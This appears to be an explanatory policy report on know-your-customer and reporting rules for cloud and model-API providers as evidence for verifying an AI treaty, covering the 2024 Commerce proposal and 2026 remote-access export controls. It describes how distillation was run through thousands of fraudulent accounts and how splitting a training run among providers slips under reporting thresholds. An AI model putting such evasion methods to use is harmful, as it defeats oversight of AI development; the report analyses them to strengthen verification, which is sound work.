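# Know-your-customer rules for cloud services and AI model APIs as a source of reports for treaty verification

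## What providers can see and what a treaty body would need to know

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a company to verify a customer's identity before or while serving them. A bank follows one when it asks for a passport and proof of address before opening an account. In January 2024 the United States Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for companies that rent out computing over the internet, for the sake of national security rather than treaty verification. An outside body checking whether states were keeping an agreement on AI would want to know who trained a large model, when, and on how many chips, and a company that knows its customers and meters what they use holds this information.

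No AI treaty with a verification body exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out customer checks and usage audits for American export controls, and suggests that the same methods could later help monitor international agreements. That would depend first on what providers' ordinary records contain.

### Renting machines and renting models

Cloud rental, or infrastructure as a service (IaaS), means paying for processing, storage or networking in someone else's data centre and running one's own software there. A start-up that wants to train a translation model might rent two thousand AI chips for a month and load its own code and data onto them. The Department of Commerce's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), describes the software as "not predefined", meaning that the customer decides what runs.

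With a model API (application programming interface), the model stays on the provider's machines, and the customer's software sends it requests and receives answers. A law firm's program, for example, might send a contract and ask for the unusual clauses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for regulators, leaves these ready-made model services outside its scope. Amazon and Google sell both cloud computing and model APIs, so one company may hold records of a customer's use of each.

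A reseller buys cloud capacity and sells it on. Suppose a hosting firm in Lisbon rents capacity from an American cloud company and resells it in smaller packages to forty local businesses. The American company's records would show only one customer, the Lisbon firm. The Department of Commerce worried that foreign resellers might not keep track of their own customers, which could leave investigators with no one able to identify those customers.

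A customer's beneficial owner is the person who actually controls it. Under the 2024 proposal, this means an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. Suppose a company is registered in Ireland and has an Irish director, but a businessman in another country owns 60 percent of its shares. A provider that checks only the company register would record the customer as Irish. Identifying the beneficial owner would reveal the businessman, which could change which state has to answer for the account under a treaty. The ownership threshold alone is easy to avoid, since five partners could own 20 percent each, and only the test of control could identify them.

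### Capability without a data centre at home

According to Heim and colleagues, training a leading model in 2024 already took tens of thousands of chips, which had to be in one facility. Other states can photograph such a facility. A state can avoid building one, or at least build a much smaller one, in two ways.

One option is for a laboratory, or a company that the state controls through a chain of owners, to rent chips in another country, train the model there and copy it home as a file.

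The other is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. The copier sends the stronger model many requests, then trains on the requests paired with their answers. The technique is common and mostly legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that laboratories use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. In the same statement, the company accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so if the laboratories spread the traffic fairly evenly, no single account would necessarily have stood out.

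Seven months later, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies, including those three, in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). According to the agencies, the requests went through the developers' own APIs, through cloud providers and through aggregators, which provide access to models from several developers and obscure data about the user. Both documents come from the accusers, but any customer who can get an account can use the route they describe.

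A developer who copies a model through distillation still has to train a model of their own, though faster and for less money, and can do that on rented chips. An API company then holds the record of the requests and a cloud company holds the record of the training, perhaps in different countries, and neither has any reason to contact the other.

### What shows up in a provider's records

The table lists the information that cloud and API providers hold in the ordinary course of business. The cloud rental entries follow Heim and colleagues, who read providers' privacy policies and conducted six interviews with cloud companies.

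| | Cloud rental | Model API |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, email, card or bank details, sometimes an identity document | Account holder and billing details; identity documents only in some circumstances |
| Network | IP addresses, type of device, times of access | Address of the caller, region that served the request |
| Quantity | Number and type of chips, hours of use, power draw, traffic between machines | Amount of text in and out of each request |
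| Content | Neither code nor training data | Text of requests and answers, unless the customer has an exemption |
| Purpose | An inference from the pattern of use | An inference from the text; nothing about later use of the answers |

A cloud company's records are most reliable on how much computing a customer used and least reliable on who the customer is. A customer can invent a name or route its connection through another country, and the provider may do little to check its identity. Companies told the Department of Commerce that there is no uniform set of data that they collect, though they normally need an email address and a means of payment. By contrast, the provider measures chip-hours itself for billing, and Heim and colleagues consider them very hard or impossible for the customer to alter.

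From the billing records a provider can work out how much computing a customer has used. Avellar and Grunewald give the sum:

operations = peak operations per second of one chip × share of that peak in actual use × seconds × number of chips

Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations if they run at 40 percent of that rate for 90 days (7.8 million seconds). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The total is only an upper limit for any one training run, because the customer may have trained several smaller models or used some of the chips to serve its own users.

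Telling these uses apart is harder. The provider does not normally look at code or data, but training has a recognisable pattern of thousands of chips under steady load, with heavy traffic among them and little to the outside. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, a classifier using such technical data told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. They doubt that it would be as accurate in a commercial data centre, because researchers had mostly run the test workloads themselves, on few types of machine. An error rate of one in twenty is also high if each error may send a customer's name to a regulator. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI chips, nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on customers who disguise their work.

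The simplest way to hide a large training run is to split it among cloud companies, which requires no disguise. The customer in the example above could spend about three weeks with each of four companies, moving the partly trained model from one to the next. Each company would accurately count about 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the European threshold. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want cloud companies to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. This would still not cover computers that the customer owns.

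Model APIs measure usage in tokens, which are fragments of words. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four count tokens for every request and can trace requests to an account. Ansari notes that an authenticated account falls short of full KYC. Region data are also limited, because they show where a request entered the provider's system and how the provider routed it, but not necessarily where the chips that processed it are located.

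Unlike a cloud provider, an API provider has the text of its customers' prompts and the model's answers. By default, OpenAI keeps this text for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Google, by Ansari's reading, keeps it for 90 days as standard and 60 days for certain models. Some customers get an exemption. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it keeps neither prompts nor answers once it has processed a request, but it concedes that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. Distillation looks like one of those risks. The provider still has exempt customers' account, billing and usage data, so it can tell that somebody sent two million requests, but perhaps not what they were about. No API provider can see what a customer does with an answer after delivery, including training a model on it.

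### How a treaty body checks a state

Under most arms-control treaties, each member state declares the relevant activities under its jurisdiction to the treaty body, the international organisation that checks whether members keep the agreement. The staff compare each declaration with other evidence, such as earlier declarations, satellite pictures and information from other members. If they find discrepancies, they ask the state to explain them, and they may send inspectors if the answers do not satisfy them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the aim as greater confidence that the other party is following the rules.

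*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear material, checks that a state's declaration is both correct and complete. Suppose a state declares three large data centres. Inspectors can test whether the declaration is correct by counting the chips in all three, but that count can't show whether the state has a fourth data centre it didn't declare. Even the counting can be laborious. When findings are ambiguous, the IAEA may retake the whole inventory of a nuclear facility, which it admits is slow and expensive.

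*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, adopts the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections for suspected undeclared sites. These inspections let one member demand a visit to a site on another's territory, but someone must first suspect the site. The commentary cites the case of Iran's undeclared enrichment, in which satellite images and documents from member states helped the IAEA.

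Providers' records could be used in a similar way. Suppose a state declares no training above an agreed size, but a cloud company in another country has rented ten thousand chips for three months to a firm whose beneficial owner is an official of that state. If the cloud company's government includes the rental in its own declaration, the two declarations conflict, and the treaty body has a reason to inquire. To find the conflict, the treaty body would need to know which state is behind the customer, how much computing the customer used across all providers, and whether the work was probably training. It would not need to see the code. For distillation, it would need to know which of many small accounts belong together, which is what API companies know least about.

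All this assumes that the provider does not want to protect the customer. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service itself. If customer and provider answer to the same government, the provider's records are little more reliable than that government's own statements. The records are therefore useful to a treaty body mainly for rentals and requests that cross a border.

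The company would normally send its report to a national authority, the office in its own government that collects information from firms and passes it to the treaty body. A chemical manufacturer, for example, files its figures with such an office, and the state makes the declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. This is partly because the treaty binds only states, and only a state can make a law that compels a firm to report and fine it for lying. Officials who must answer for the whole declaration also want to see the figures before foreign inspectors do, and a firm with trade secrets in its returns would rather dispute their disclosure with its own government. The drawback is that a government can leave out information, which the treaty body must then detect by other means.

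### Five questions about any reporting system

Banks, chemical plants and cloud companies report on very different things, but the same five questions bring out how each system works.

1. Whom does the firm identify? It may be the name on the account, the beneficial owner, or the reseller's customer two steps away. A system that stops at the account holder will mostly find resellers and shell companies.

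2. What triggers a report? A threshold report is due whenever a measurable quantity passes a set level, and customers can respond by splitting what they do. A suspicion report is due when the firm judges conduct to be suspicious, so two firms may treat the same customer differently.

3. What does it contain? A name and a total of chip-hours reveal little about a customer's business. The text of a month's requests could reveal most of it.

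4. Who may read it, and for what purpose? A foreign customer might accept that inspectors add up its chip-hours and still object if prosecutors, tax officials or an intelligence service can open the same file.

5. Who bears the cost? Staff and software are the obvious part. Customers pay in privacy, and providers may pay in lost trade: during the consultation that preceded the 2024 proposal, some commenters told the Department of Commerce that the accompanying power to restrict foreign customers' accounts would push business towards companies with headquarters outside the United States.

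## The 2024 Commerce Department proposal for cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, keep the records for two years, and report whenever a foreign customer trained a large AI model. The proposal has some gaps because the Department was mainly targeting hackers.

### From rented servers to AI training

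The proposal began as a response to hacking from rented servers. According to the Department of Commerce, foreign hackers would rent American servers for a short time, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators could obtain the records. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which instructed the Commerce Secretary to propose identity checks for the foreign customers of American IaaS companies. The order relies mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency.

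Section 1 of the order covers identity checks, records and possible exemptions. Section 2 provides for "special measures", which ban or set conditions on the accounts of particular foreign persons or of customers in particular countries. Both sections have counterparts in American banking law. A provider's written procedure is called a Customer Identification Program (CIP), a name also used in banking law.

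In September 2021 the Department asked for comments and received 21. Commenters generally supported identity checks, though some predicted the checks would fail because capable hackers know how to get past them. Companies warned of substantial costs and asked for a "risk-based" approach, in which each would design checks to suit its own services and customers.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, extended the plan to AI training. Section 4.2(c) instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require American cloud companies to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". At a minimum, the report had to identify the foreign person and disclose the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers would have to file the same report through their American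 supplier, or the supplier could no longer sell to them. Section 4.2(d) would also require foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities.

The 2024 proposal implements both orders. Its identity checks are based on the 2021 order and its training reports on the 2023 order, a division that became important in 2025.

### Which companies and which customers

The broad definition of an IaaS product covers free trials, virtual machines that share one computer, and whole computers rented to a single customer. The Department of Commerce also meant to include proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers. It excluded domain name registration because registrars supply no computing. It is doubtful whether a model API fits the definition, which is built around the customer's own software.

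Any US person who offers such a product is a provider, including American resellers but not foreign subsidiaries. Commenters had argued in 2021 that covering subsidiaries would go beyond the president's order, and the Department agreed. If an American cloud company's Dutch subsidiary rented chips in a Dutch data centre to a laboratory in a third country, it would not have to report the laboratory unless it was reselling its parent's service. A treaty body would learn of the rental only if the Netherlands had a similar rule.

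The rule applies to an account unless the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. Anyone located in the United States counts as a US person, so a foreign laboratory could have an employee in California open the account. The provider would then have to find out for itself that she was acting for the laboratory.

### What the provider must find out and keep

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to collect (§ 7.302):

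- the customer's full name, and for a company every name under which it does business
- a street address and the places from which the customer will use the service
- for a company, the jurisdiction under whose laws it was formed and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and a telephone number
- the IP addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access (the provider would go on collecting these once the account was open).

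The provider would then verify the identity of the customer and its beneficial owners with documents, by other means, or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were. The Department of Commerce decided against requiring national identity numbers, which it considered too burdensome to verify. Each provider would set out in its customer identification program (CIP) whether to refuse the account, restrict it, monitor it more closely or close it if a check failed.

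For a treaty body, the main weakness in this list is that a beneficial owner must be an individual. Suppose a ministry owns all the shares of a company that rents chips. No individual owns 25 percent of the company, so the provider would have to ask who exercises "substantial control", a phrase the Department was still inviting comments on. The company might name its managing director. The form would then show the director's name and the country of incorporation, but it might not identify the ministry, which the treaty body most needs to know about.

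Providers would have to keep identity records for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it, a period the Department chose to give law enforcement time to obtain them. The records would include identifying information, the documents and methods used to verify it, and how the provider resolved any discrepancy. Providers would not have to record chip-hours or power draw, so they would keep that data only as long as they needed it for billing or taxes. An inspector asking about a training run three years later might find no record of who the customer was or how much computing they used.

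### Resellers, certificates and exemptions

An American provider could sell to a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own CIP to the same standard (§ 7.303). The Lisbon hosting firm with forty customers would have to identify all forty. Its American supplier would have to hand over the firm's written CIP within 10 days of the Department's request, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the firm had not fixed known failings. The Department could not easily fine a company outside American jurisdiction, such as the Lisbon firm, but it could make the American supplier cut the company off.

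Every year, each provider would certify to the Department that its CIP was up to date (§ 7.304). The provider would also have to list all its foreign resellers, describe its customer base in foreign jurisdictions, give the number of foreign accounts it had failed to verify, and describe the tools it used to detect a large training run. A national authority could use the certificates to identify which companies ought to be sending reports. If a provider listed sixty resellers and passed on no training reports from any of them for three years, an official would have a reason to ask how it was checking for large training runs.

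The Secretary could exempt a provider from the CIP duties if it ran an approved programme against abuse of its services (§ 7.306). The Secretary would consider whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with law enforcement and shared data on abuse with other companies. The exemption would not cover training reports, so an exempt provider would still have to report a customer's address, payment details and ultimate owner, even though the ordinary duty to collect them would not apply. It would have to either run the checks anyway for its largest customers or compile the report afterwards from what the customer chose to disclose.

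Special measures (§ 7.307) could last up to a year at a time, and providers would have at least 180 days to comply. Before banning a country's customers or setting conditions for them, the Secretary would have to weigh, among other things, how much malicious activity came from that country and whether the measure would put American providers at a serious competitive disadvantage. The grounds are limited to malicious cyber activity, so training a large model would not be enough on its own. Still, the office that received a training report naming a foreign laboratory could also recommend cutting off that laboratory's access, and the laboratory's government would know this when deciding whether to accept the reports as neutral evidence.

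### The training report

Section 7.308 would require a provider to report whenever it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction, meaning one that is by, for or on behalf of a foreign person and "results or could result" in the training of a large model of the kind described in the 2023 order. A transaction would also become covered if the plans changed, for example because a model proved more capable during training than the parties expected.

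The Commerce Department took its definition of knowledge from American export-control law. A provider has knowledge of a fact if it is certain of it or aware that it is highly probable. Officials may infer that awareness if the provider deliberately ignored what it knew or avoided finding out. In one of the Department's examples, an American company invests in a foreign company and pays part of the investment in credits for its own computing infrastructure. It has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a large model. The proposed rule would cover the transaction, even though nobody has trained anything yet and the agreement is formally an investment.

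This makes the report a mixture of a threshold report and a suspicion report. The size of the model sets the threshold, but a provider that honestly does not know what its customer is doing does not have to report. A cloud company would learn this mostly from sales negotiations and the pattern of use. The Department recognised the difficulty and asked whether it should adopt "red flags", signs that would create a presumption that a customer was training such a model. Renting more than a certain number of chips would be an obvious candidate.

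The provider would have to file its report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to report to its American supplier, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Suppose a laboratory signs a contract on 1 March for a training run that starts on 1 April. The Department would have the report by 16 March if the laboratory rented directly, and by 31 March if it went through a reseller. Either way, the report would arrive before the run began, so an inspector would have time to ask questions before it ended.

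The table lists the required contents. The Department did not specify where a provider would get each item, so the right-hand column is an inference from the records cloud companies usually hold.

| Required in the report | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| Name, address, country of formation, beneficial owners | Identity check; for the owners, often the customer's word |
| Payment details, email, telephone, IP addresses with times of access | The provider's own records |
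| Estimated number of operations in the training run | The contract or the customer's plans |
| Expected start and completion dates | The contract or the customer's plans |
| Training practices, including the model of the main AI chip | The provider's records for the chip, the customer for the rest |
| Measures to protect the trained model's weights from theft | The customer |
| Security incidents in the past four years that exposed weights or source code | The customer |

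Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A government could use the last two items to judge how easily a third party could steal the trained model, but the provider could seldom check the answers.

The reported number of operations is an estimate made before or near the start of a run. A provider would have to correct a report that was wrong when filed, but the proposed rule does not require a routine report at the end of the run. If a customer planned for 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and used twice that, the provider could leave the original report uncorrected. A second report giving the metered total after the last invoice would be more useful for treaty verification than the first, and would take the provider little effort. The Department could request additional information, but only about activities or risks that raised U.S. national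 security concerns.

The list doesn't include the number of chips or the address of the data centre. An inspector could roughly estimate the number of chips from the number of operations, the dates and the chip model, but would need another source for the location before inspecting the site.

Failure to report would carry a civil penalty of up to $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The maximum civil penalty on a $100 million rental would therefore be $200 million. Wilful violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

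### The report as treaty evidence

The reports cover only foreign customers, which is their most serious limitation for a treaty body. If an American laboratory with American owners trains a model on an American cloud, no report is due, whatever the size of the model. A Chinese diplomat reading the American reports would learn which foreign laboratories, including Chinese ones, had rented American machines, but nothing about the American laboratories that presumably worry China most. If every party to an agreement adopted the same rule, their national authorities would together hold reports on large cross-border rentals but none on domestic training.

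In September 2024 the Department proposed a companion rule that would have required American developers to report every quarter on their own training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters. These reports would have filled part of the gap, but the developers would have supplied the figures themselves, and only the US government would have received them.

The proposal also left the threshold to later "interpretive rules", which the Department of Commerce could revise as technology advanced. The 2023 order had set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations, combined with a minimum size for the computing cluster. Leaving the number open makes sense for a domestic regulator because a fixed figure soon goes out of date. Under a treaty, it would let one party alone decide what every party's providers had to report, or let each party choose its own figure, in which case two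 declarations could disagree even if both were accurate.

Even with an agreed threshold, a customer could stay below it by dividing the work among providers. In the earlier calculation, ten thousand chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip in 2024, performed about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Reaching 10²⁶ in the same time takes about 32,000 of them. If the customer rents them all from one provider, that provider can see that the total will reach the threshold. If it rents about 10,700 from each of three providers, each meters only about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. None of the three has knowledge of a covered transaction, so the Department receives no reports from which it could calculate the total.

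Running one training job across three sites at once is awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The customer could avoid this by renting all 32,000 chips from each provider in turn, for 30 days each. Each provider would still meter only a third of the operations, but it would see a single customer using a very large cluster. A second trigger based on the number of chips would catch a customer who moves from provider to provider, but not one who uses all three at once.

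Lowering the reporting level would help with both. If a customer splits a run evenly among *n* providers, each provider has to report at 1/*n* of the level that matters for the run to be caught. The Department judged in 2024 that four large companies dominated the American market. If each reported at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a run of 10²⁶ could no longer be hidden by splitting it evenly among those four. Somebody would then have to recognise that three or four customers with different names had the same owner, and the most useful entry on the form for doing so would be the ultimate beneficial owner.

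A treaty body would need new legal authority to see either the providers' identity records or the reports that the Commerce Department receives. Under § 7.302(e)(3), a provider must keep its identity records from third parties unless access is "otherwise consistent with this subpart or lawful". A treaty body is a third party, and no American law currently gives it access. The restriction does not apply to reports that the Department has already received, but the proposal has no provision for passing these to an international organisation, and a general criminal statute forbids federal officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority.

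The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which drafted the cloud rule, already administers reporting by private companies under the Chemical Weapons Convention and a US agreement with the IAEA, according to the department's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*. It uses regulations written specifically for those two purposes. An AI agreement could follow this precedent, but it would need a third set of regulations specifying what the bureau may pass on and to whom.

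### What it would cost, and who objected

The Department's cost estimates in the Federal Register (2024) range from about $277,000 to $171.7 million a year, with one-off costs spread over ten years at a discount rate of 7 percent.

| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Checking identities and keeping records | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the CIP | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
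| Processing reports on resellers and foreign customers, including training reports | $25,525 | $15.2 million |
| Annual certificates | $34,580 | $6.6 million |
| Learning the rule, writing the first CIP, instructing resellers | $41,208 | $5.6 million |
| Total | $276,633 | $171.7 million |

The range is so wide mainly because the Department did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low estimate is based on 25 providers. The high estimate adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though the Department acknowledged that most of them probably do not sell cloud computing. The Department assumed that each firm would open between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year, and that each account would take 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39. Even 1,000 looks low for the four companies that dominate the market. The low estimate for checking identities is $77,880 for the whole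 country, which would pay for about four months of one manager's time at the Department's hourly rate.

The other figures are no more reliable. The Department of Commerce estimated the government's own cost at $409,200, based on 500 notifications that two officials would each review for ten hours at $102.30 an hour, but those numbers multiply to $1,023,000. The department left out foreign resellers' costs because it had no way of counting the resellers, and it could not put a value on the benefits.

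Checking identities and updating the CIP make up 84 percent of the high estimate of the cost, because they apply to every foreign account, even that of a student renting a small server. The Department expected a single training report to take about 20 minutes on average. That seems optimistic for a form that covers four years of security incidents at another company, but even two weeks of work would cost little compared with renting 32,000 chips for three months. A treaty that required full identity checks only for customers above a certain size would avoid most of the cost.

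Companies and policy groups had until 29 April 2024 to respond. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association, objected that the definition of an IaaS product "lacks a coherent and rational scope" and that the Department had given too little guidance on what a compliant risk-based programme would require. The second complaint stems from the Department's decision to let companies design their own checks, as they had asked in 2021, which left them unsure what would pass an inspection. A treaty body would have a related problem, since one provider's checks on a "verified" customer could be weaker than another's.

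In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, argued that the government had not presented clear evidence that identity checks would work better than other measures against the malicious use of American clouds. It also warned that the proposal could damage foreign trust in American providers by making it look as if the government was interfering with their users, even if it was not. Other commenters predicted that AI developers acting in good faith would move to providers outside the United States to avoid the checks, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Some commenters wanted the Department to drop the disclosure requirements entirely, while others asked for a narrower list of products and providers.

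Agencies normally reply to comments when they issue the final rule, so the only replies on record are to comments from the 2021 round. In those replies, the Department of Commerce acknowledged that some companies would face costs but said the checks would take account of each provider's size and risks. It maintained that the relevant privacy laws either did not protect the data or had exceptions that covered them. It responded to the warning about lost business only by saying that it had tried to keep costs down, for instance by drawing on existing sanctions procedures.

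The prediction that developers would leave is plausible when a rule binds only one country's providers. It would be much less plausible under an agreement whose parties all had the same rule, because customers could not avoid the rule by moving from one party's cloud to another's. They could still move to providers in countries outside the agreement.

### Status since 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. A presidential notice of March 2026 records the revocation and still lists Executive Order 13984, issued in 2021, among the measures under the national emergency over cyberattacks. The identity checks and special measures are therefore still backed by a presidential order, but the training reports are not, because § 7.308 was written to carry out section 4.2(c) of the revoked order. The basis for foreign resellers' duties is less clear. Section 4.2(d) was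 revoked too, but the 2021 order also mentions "sub-lessees", which might be enough to support identity checks on a reseller's customers.

The proposal seems to have stalled. The Department of Commerce's official record lists it as a proposed rule, with the regulatory tracking number RIN 0694-AJ35. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a public database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as proposed and not enacted in a copy from March 2025. In its priorities for the 2026 fiscal year, the department named three main projects for the Bureau of Industry and Security, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones, but did not include the cloud rule. None of these documents records a withdrawal or a final rule, so whether the proposal is formally still pending remains unconfirmed.

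Reviving the training reports would probably not require an act of Congress. President Biden relied on the same emergency powers as the 2021 order, and a later president could issue a similar instruction. In 2026, however, the government turned to export controls to deal with foreign customers who use American chips remotely.

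## Export controls on remote access to AI chips in 2026

Export controls cover goods, software and technology that leave a country or change hands abroad. A customer who rents a chip over the internet receives none of these, because the chip stays where it is and only data are transferred. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls within the Commerce Department, concluded in an advisory opinion that its regulations did not apply to providing grid or cloud computing capacity. It reaffirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that needed a licence to ship a chip to China could therefore let a customer in China use the same chip remotely without a licence.

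This mattered more once BIS began to restrict AI chips in 2022. From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China). BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that this applied even if the company receiving the chips was located elsewhere. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore could not buy ten thousand advanced chips without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian data centre that had bought them lawfully.

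Chinese companies rented such chips. The Korean news report *US Government Moves to Block Chinese Firms' Roundabout Use of AI Chips Overseas* (Hwang, 2026) cites a November 2025 Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training new models in South-East Asian data centres. Licence requirements already covered AI training for certain military and intelligence purposes, but not ordinary commercial rental.

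### The January 2026 rule for chips sold to China

The measure that introduced customer identification into the export rules also relaxed them. On 15 January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell certain chips to users in China and Macau, and began to review them case by case. The change covers chips already on sale in the United States with a total processing performance (TPP, the American export-control measure of a chip's computing power) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify.

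To get a case-by-case review, the exporter must meet nine conditions set out in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026):

1. State how many units it has shipped to American customers, and give the chip's technical specifications.
2. Show that the sale will not delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from them.
3. Show that the total TPP of that chip sent to China and Macau is at most 50 percent of the total sent to customers in the United States.
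4. Confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and that no military or blacklisted user will have remote access to them.
5. Obtain from the recipient a description of its KYC procedures for keeping such users out, and submit it to BIS.
6. List the intended remote users who will rent the chips and who are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there.
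7. If the recipient rents out computing, verify that barred users will get no access to the chips or to algorithms trained on them, and that trained weights will go only to users disclosed on the licence or approved by BIS.
8. Describe the physical security of the recipient's site.
9. Confirm that an independent laboratory in the United States will test every shipment, which it may do by sampling.

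The list of remote users resembles a declaration to a treaty body, because it links a known set of chips to the companies that will use them. However, the exporter submits it with the application, so it names intended users and does not show how much computing each one later used. A French laboratory that rented the chips would not have to be listed. The information also comes from the recipient, which would usually be a Chinese company and could hardly reveal a military customer against its government's wishes. BIS reserves the right to confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but the rule does not set up inspections in China.

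The laboratory test is better evidence because it does not depend on the recipient. An inspector who knew each chip's tested TPP and the number of chips shipped could calculate the maximum computing power the shipment could add to a Chinese data centre.

BIS expected 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. That looks low for a form that includes another company's customer list and KYC procedures. The export regulations also require five years of record-keeping, compared with two years in the 2024 proposal for cloud companies.

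### From a bill in Congress to a rule

In the same month, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, Hwang reports. The bill would let the government restrict the access that China and other countries of concern have to advanced technology through the cloud. Its current status in the Senate is unconfirmed.

The administration instead issued its own rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies even though the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export-control law to skip the usual prior notice and comment, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

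A rule made in this way is also easy to withdraw. The November rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that BIS published in January 2025 but never enforced. Another government deciding whether to rely on American customer checks would have to consider that the next administration might drop them.

### What the November rule requires

The new control, § 744.24 of the export regulations, applies to the chip rather than to the rental service. A seller needs a licence to export an advanced chip, or to pass it on abroad, if the seller has "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chip to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to a company from Macau or a member of Country Group D:5. The group has 24 members, according to Huxiu's *The Impact of the New US Chip Rule on South-East Asian Data Centre Investment* (2026), a Chinese analysis. BIS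 decides applications case by case.

The control also applies to chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Johor bought its chips for Malaysian banks and later rents most of them to a Chinese laboratory, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) treats this as a change that requires a licence, and the owner or operator has to apply. The 2009 opinion that renting is not an export can therefore formally remain in place, though Wiley considers its scope much narrower.

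An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several of its own buildings, because the rule adds up the computing in "linked data centers". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is less clear whether the rule also adds up computing across customers. Morrison Foerster refers to computing provided to "companies" from listed countries, whereas Wiley's summary refers to "an entity". Ten Chinese start-ups with 100 chips each could put a data centre over the limit if the total covers all such customers, but none of them would count if the limit applies to each customer separately. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on both the threshold and how computing is added up.

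The nationality test is based on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. If a laboratory in Beijing owns a holding company in Dublin, which owns the Singapore firm that signs the rental contract, the customer counts as Chinese. Indirect access counts too, so a Singaporean reseller between the data centre and the laboratory would make no difference.

"Knowledge" has the same meaning as in the 2024 proposal, so officials can hold deliberate ignorance against a seller or an operator. BIS also requires data centre operators and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", which means finding out whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. The chip exporter usually has no contract with the data centre's customers, so in practice it must get this information from the operator, which must in turn ask any reseller.

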